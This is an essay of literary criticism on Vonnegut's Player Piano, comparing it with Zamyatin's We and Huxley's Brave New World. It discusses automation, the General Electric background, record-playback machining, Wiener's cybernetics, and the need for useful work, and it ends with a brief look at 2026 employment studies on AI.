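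Morse agrees with Paul. He calls Bud a "true takaru", a slave of the machine, who can't tell means from ends and is about to put himself out of work again. This fairly describes where the repairs will lead, but it leaves out why the two men are so happy. They are doing skilled work that people want, which the system had denied them. But the work they love is making machines that replace people, and bringing down the government wouldn't change that.

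In *We*, I-330 has a more hopeful view of why no victory is final. When D-503 tells her that the One State's revolution was the last, she asks him, as a mathematician, to name the last number. He says there isn't one, and she asks how there can be a last revolution. The analogy doesn't prove anything about governments, but it's a good way to argue with a man who thinks the State is as certain as mathematics. Ginsburg, who translated *We* into English, treats the idea that there is no last revolution as central to Zamyatin's own beliefs, along with another of I-330's lines, "I want to want for myself."

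I-330 argues that revolutions are endless, so people can always overthrow the One State. Von Neumann tells Paul something similar at the roadblock: "This isn't the end, you know. Nothing ever is." In Ilium, this also means that people can always rebuild what they have just overthrown. I-330's argument likewise implies that the Mephi couldn't expect their own victory to be final.

### How well the remark fits

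If Vonnegut took his plot from *Brave New World*, he changed most of it. His story of a privileged technical man who doubts the system, falls in with an organised underground and becomes part of a large uprising is much closer to *We*. D-503 and Paul even look at machinery in similar ways. D-503 watches the lathes and cranks at the shipyard and sees a "grandiose mechanical ballet". Paul looks down the length of Building 58 and imagines squads of gymnasts, then laughs with delight at the machines that braid insulation, which look to him like a thousand little dancers.

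This doesn't show that Vonnegut had read *We* by 1952. He had worked among engineers and machinery, so he didn't need Zamyatin to write about them. He also read Wells. In Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), the organisers of an uprising use a famous man as their figurehead, much as the Ghost Shirts use Paul.

*Player Piano* resembles *Brave New World* mostly in its setting. Both governments keep people quiet chiefly through comfort and security, with police in reserve, and both novels use an outsider to show how strange the arrangement is. The rebels' complaints differ, however. People in Ilium want something useful to do, and hardly any of them want to suffer, whereas John demands the right to be unhappy. That idea also runs through *We*, and the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2021) traces Zamyatin's use of it to Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), where choosing suffering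 over happiness is part of being free.

The closest parallel in *Brave New World* to the revolt in *Player Piano* may be the Cyprus experiment, which takes up a single paragraph. Mond predicts that people will smash things if they have to do work far below what they were made for. The rebels in *Player Piano* do this, then start restoring the old system, as the survivors on Cyprus do.

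## Work, machines and human purpose

After describing the Cyprus experiment, Mond tells John about one in Ireland, where the government had cut the working day to four hours more than a century and a half earlier. The only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. Lower-caste workers normally do seven and a half hours of light work, and the Irish found the extra leisure so unpleasant that they took the drug to escape it. The World State therefore leaves thousands of plans for labour-saving processes unused in its Inventions Office. It could also make all its food synthetically, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer.

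In Zamyatin's *We*, D-503 recalls a grimmer story that every schoolchild in the One State knows. As an experiment, the State freed three Numbers from work for a month. They could go where they liked, but they hung around their old workplaces and looked in hungrily. They stood in the squares for hours, sawing and planing the air. On the tenth day they joined hands, walked into the water to the sound of the State's march, and drowned.

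Neither story is good evidence about people in general. Mond is defending his own policy, and the tale of the three Numbers is what the One State would want its schools to teach. Both governments had also trained these people to need their work, in Huxley's case by conditioning that began in the bottle. Vonnegut tries the same experiment on a whole country of ordinary Americans. The managers in *Player Piano* install any machine that can do a job more cheaply than a person, and nobody holds inventions back.

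### General Electric

Vonnegut could have found the idea of unwanted leisure in Huxley, but he based the machines on what he saw at work. He wrote publicity for General Electric in Schenectady from 1947 to 1950, mostly for its research laboratory, where he talked to the scientists every day. In 1949 he saw a computer-operated milling machine cut blades for gas turbines. He compared the blades' shapes to Brancusi's sculptures and said they were very expensive for a machinist to cut. The engineers expected to run all sorts of machines with punched cards. Vonnegut told Standish that this made perfect sense and wasn't vicious, but that it was hard on people who took "their dignity" from the work they did.

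In another interview, quoted by Morse, Vonnegut added that milling-machine operators were then among the best-paid machinists in the world. He also found looms and spinning machines that worked the same way. So he had watched a machine do the work of some of the most skilled people in the factory. This may be why the first worker he shows in the novel is a master machinist rather than a labourer.

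Vonnegut also drew on a type of scientist he met at the laboratory. He knew Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize winner who worked with Vonnegut's brother, believed that the truth could never hurt anyone, and took no interest in what other people did with his discoveries. The managers in *Player Piano* are innocent in much the same way. Kroner, who runs the Eastern Division, loves his engineers like sons and sincerely thinks they are doing good. Vonnegut, who had been writing publicity himself, has Lasher tell Paul that advertising men made up the heroic story of the American manager to make big business popular, and that the managers have since come to believe it: "Yesterday's snow job becomes today's sermon."

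Vonnegut's memories of the company may not be reliable, though. He liked to boast that General Electric closed the island where its executives held their summer games, the model for the Meadows, after his book came out. But Morse cites a 1954 history in which Paul Keating wrote that the company had used the island mainly between 1910 and 1930 and had given it up by the 1950s. Vonnegut may have been satirizing a practice that had already ended.

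### Hertz's tape

Engineers in the 1940s were working on two ways to make a machine tool run without a machinist. In record-playback, a skilled machinist makes the first part by hand while a device records the movements of the controls on magnetic tape. The tape then drives motors that repeat those movements on every later part. In numerical control, a programmer works out the cutter's path from a drawing of the part, without a machinist having to make one first, and codes it as a list of positions and speeds on punched cards or tape.

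The milling machine Vonnegut remembered sounds more like numerical control than record-playback, since it ran on punched cards and cut a shape that was hard to make by hand. But the method in the novel is record-playback, which General Electric's engineers in Schenectady had also been developing.

In the first chapter of Vonnegut's novel, one small loop of tape controls fifty lathes. Paul helped to record it thirteen years earlier, when he, Finnerty and Shepherd had just received their doctorates. They asked a foreman for his best man, Rudy Hertz, recorded his movements at the lathe as he made a shaft for a small motor, and took him across the street for a beer. Hertz didn't quite understand the equipment but was delighted that they had picked him out of thousands. Paul can now make as many lathes as he likes repeat what Hertz did that afternoon.

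Paul thinks of the tape as the essence of Hertz as far as the economy is concerned. He remembers that Hertz adored a collie and thought the world could be saved if everyone read a Bible verse each night, none of which is on the tape.

Paul assumes Hertz is dead or senile, then runs into him in the saloon in Homestead. Hertz is toothless and confused, but he holds out his huge hands and says there aren't two like them anywhere. He was about to retire when the engineers recorded him, so the tape probably did him very little harm. The younger men at the bar are the ones who lost their jobs, and some of them smashed machines in the riots. They stare at Paul while Hertz shows him off as a friend. Lasher, whom Paul doesn't know yet, pretends to be a father whose son has failed the tests for college, where 600 applicants were competing for 27 places. Paul suggests that the boy open a repair shop.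 Lasher answers that every man laid off has had the same idea, and that Ilium would end up with "one repairman for every broken article".

Hertz then puts a nickel in the player piano that gives Vonnegut's novel its title and plays a song in Paul's honour. He points to the keys going up and down by themselves and tells Paul, "You can almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out," unaware that he is describing what Paul did to him. The next night, after closing time, Finnerty plays the same badly out-of-tune piano by hand, so fiercely that the bartender is afraid to interrupt.

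### Who controls the shop floor

American industry mostly chose numerical control over record-playback. In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble argues that other methods were equally promising, but that industry rejected them because they let skilled workers control production, while numerical control gave that power to managers and programmers. He disputes that industry chose it because it was technically better or cheaper. Researchers developed it in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the US Air Force, rather than manufacturers trying to save money, created the market for it.

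Noble's account is persuasive about why managers liked numerical control, but it probably understates the technical reasons. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, and record-playback helps little with a part that a machinist can hardly make even once. Numerical control also did not deskill machinists in most small shops. A small shop often couldn't afford a separate programming office, so the machinist who ran the machine might also write or correct its programs. The loss of control that Noble describes best fits big plants, such as the General Electric works in Massachusetts that he studies in detail.

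*Player Piano* also suggests that record-playback protected skilled workers less than Noble's argument requires. The engineers depend on Hertz for only one afternoon. After that they own the tape, and during the riots they lock the master copies in steel boxes. Hertz would have kept some power if the Works had needed a new kind of shaft every month, but it needs the same one for thirteen years. A skilled worker's bargaining power under record-playback therefore depends a good deal on how often the product changes.

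### The engineer who abolished his own job

Bud Calhoun has the fourth-best-paid job in Ilium, managing the petroleum terminal, until he invents a gadget that runs the whole place. He tells Paul, with a mixture of pride and remorse, that it does the work better than he did. The gadget puts him and 71 others out of work. The personnel machines then strike out his job classification, P-128, so no plant in the country can hire anyone to do that kind of work. Paul would like to hire him at the Works, but he is allotted only one lubrication engineer and already has one.

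Bud learns nothing from losing his job. Soon afterwards he tells his girlfriend Katharine Finch, Paul's secretary, that a machine could do what she does, and she cries. Paul then hears Bud say that it wouldn't be hard to replace "him" with a gadget either, and is fairly sure that Bud means Paul. When Bud joins the Ghost Shirts, they ask for a cheap armoured car, and he adds radar and flails to his sketch. He says he only wants time and equipment to play with. Vonnegut presents him as incapable of resentment.

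Bud is a more awkward case for the rebels than Hertz. They can blame the managers for what happened to the machinists, but the managers didn't order Bud's invention, and he would have built it under any government. He later repairs the drink machine in the same spirit. If people like Bud find purpose in inventing things that take away other people's work, a society can't give everyone a purpose just by letting them do what they are good at.

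### Wiener's industrial revolutions

Vonnegut took much of the theory behind the novel from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Katharine admires a passage in one of Paul's speeches about two industrial revolutions. The first devalued muscle work, and the second devalued routine mental work. Paul tells her that Wiener said this in the 1940s. When she asks whether there will be a third, he supposes it has already begun, with computers such as EPICAC that devalue human thinking, and she says she hopes she won't live to see the end of it.

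In *Cybernetics* (1948), as Morse notes, Wiener wrote that after the second revolution an average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". His answer was a society built on values other than buying and selling. The critic David Hughes, whom Morse cites, thinks Vonnegut relied less on *Cybernetics* than on Wiener's popular version, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). There Wiener calls the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and says that anyone who competes with it has to accept a slave's conditions. Kroner makes a similar comparison at the country club, boasting that one big motor in a steel mill does more work than all the slaves in the United States at the time of the Civil War.

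Wiener also appealed to Vonnegut as a scientist who had refused to cooperate with industry and the government. Vonnegut told Standish about an article in the *Atlantic* in which Wiener said he would give them no more information because they had no humane uses for it. Vonnegut's three years among scientists like Langmuir help explain why this impressed him. Paul, a much feebler rebel, quotes Wiener in a speech that congratulates the managers.

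### Income without useful work

Anita defends the system better than any of the managers do. When Paul comes home from the saloon upset about Lasher's imaginary son, she asks whether the boy is starving. Paul admits that nobody starves. She says the boy has a home and warm clothes, and is no worse off than if he were running a stupid machine, swearing at it and coming to work hungover. Paul can't answer her and says she is right.

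Vonnegut answers her a few chapters later, when Paul's car breaks down near a squad from the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. A former millwright finds an air leak in the fuel pump. Paul expects to wait a week for a new gasket, but the man cuts one out of the sweatband of his hat in five minutes. The others crowd round to pass him tools, and those who can't get near the engine clean the battery or tighten the valve caps on the tyres. Paul offers the man ten dollars, and he takes five. He says it's the first money he has earned in five years and he ought to frame it.

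The Corps already gives these men jobs and wages, but they lack work that someone needs. This is the best argument in the novel, and Professor von Neumann makes it openly in a letter he writes for the Ghost Shirts in Paul's name. He writes that people can't be happy unless they are "engaged in enterprises that make them feel useful". The letter persuades Baer, the Eastern Division's chief engineer, to clear out his desk and leave, while Kroner dismisses it as mere words.

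Some people in Homestead invent jobs for themselves. Alfy makes his living by watching bands on television with the sound off and betting on what they are playing. He wins ten dollars from Paul twice. He worries about his weak classical repertory and looks down on men who only know the new hits. EBSCO cites him as an example of how closely the characters tie identity to employment. Alfy is funny, but the others in the saloon respect him, and even men from the Corps nod when he insults the Corps.

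Near the end of Player Piano, Halyard offers to modernise the Shah's country completely at no cost, with American engineers surveying its resources, testing and classifying its people and setting up the machinery. Before he agrees, the Shah wants Halyard to ask EPICAC "what people are for". Rebels in fancy dress have blocked the road, so he gets no answer. EPICAC is a computer that plans production and could hardly have given him one anyway. It can calculate how many people the economy needs, and the managers in Ilium have treated that number as the measure of people's worth.

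Vonnegut returned to the question for decades. Morse finds it again in *The Sirens of Titan* (1959), in which a race of creatures asks its machines what its highest purpose is and learns that it has none. In *Galápagos* (1985), a woman who teaches Japanese flower arranging loses her self-respect when her husband's computer learns to teach it too. In *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater* (1965), the science-fiction writer Kilgore Trout says that machines will eventually make almost everyone worthless as a producer, and that the problem is how to love people "who have no use".

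The Ghost Shirts want to make people useful again, while Trout wants reasons to treasure people who will never be useful. The epigraph of *Player Piano* also hints at Trout's view. It comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where the lilies of the field neither toil nor spin, yet are more splendid than Solomon.

### What the rebels would do instead

The Ghost Shirts have only a rough idea of what should follow the revolt. In their letter, they propose that people control machines again, and that the country consider how each new technology would affect people's lives before adopting it. They accept that replacing workers isn't always bad. When the prosecutor at Paul's trial asks which machines the rebels meant to destroy, Paul says, "That would have to be worked out." He adds that the first step is to get Americans to agree on limits, although he is on trial for a plan to use force.

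The Ghost Shirts' main proposal is close to what Mond already does, which is to hold back inventions for the sake of the workers. Someone in their America would have to decide which improvements to keep from the public, and they don't say in the letter who that would be. It's hard to see how that person would differ from a World Controller, except perhaps in answering to voters. Finnerty's version, "Men doing men's work, women doing women's work," is even less promising, and he says it in front of Paul's only woman colleague at the Works.

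The rebels also remember the old jobs too kindly. Paul recalls hearing that some of the women who watched over the braiding machines would still be sitting there staring long after quitting time. He tells Lasher that people complained constantly about their jobs when they had them. Lasher replies that workers had lost the sense of taking part long before they lost their jobs, because half of them no longer understood the machines they ran or what they were making. If he is right, giving people back those jobs wouldn't restore their dignity.

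A demanding job does not protect anyone in the novel either. Finnerty had one of the highest posts in the country and nearly shot himself. He blames loneliness and "the not belonging anywhere". When Vonnegut spoke to Standish two decades later, he sounded much more like Finnerty than like the letter. He said that the factory system had broken up communities by making people move for work, and that Americans would be happier living near large extended families. He admitted that he had not researched this because he was afraid of finding out that it was wrong.

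In Player Piano, Vonnegut may partly confuse the need for purpose or company with a need for industrial jobs. He does separate being useful from being paid, as the gasket scene shows, but he writes little about useful work outside employment, such as bringing up children or looking after the sick, which would still need doing in Ilium. He is convincing about how badly people take it when nobody needs them, but less so in suggesting that they have to be needed in factories.

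### Readers in the age of chatbots

After finishing the novel, a writer for ScreenFish asked ChatGPT how EPICAC would have answered the Shah's question. The reply was "dark and cold", and the two went on to discuss whether EPICAC could imagine a being cleverer than itself that valued humanity. Employment studies from 2026 have so far found nothing like the displacement in Ilium. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. These young workers are perhaps closer to Lasher's imaginary son in *Player Piano*, who can't get in, than to the machinists who lost their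 jobs.
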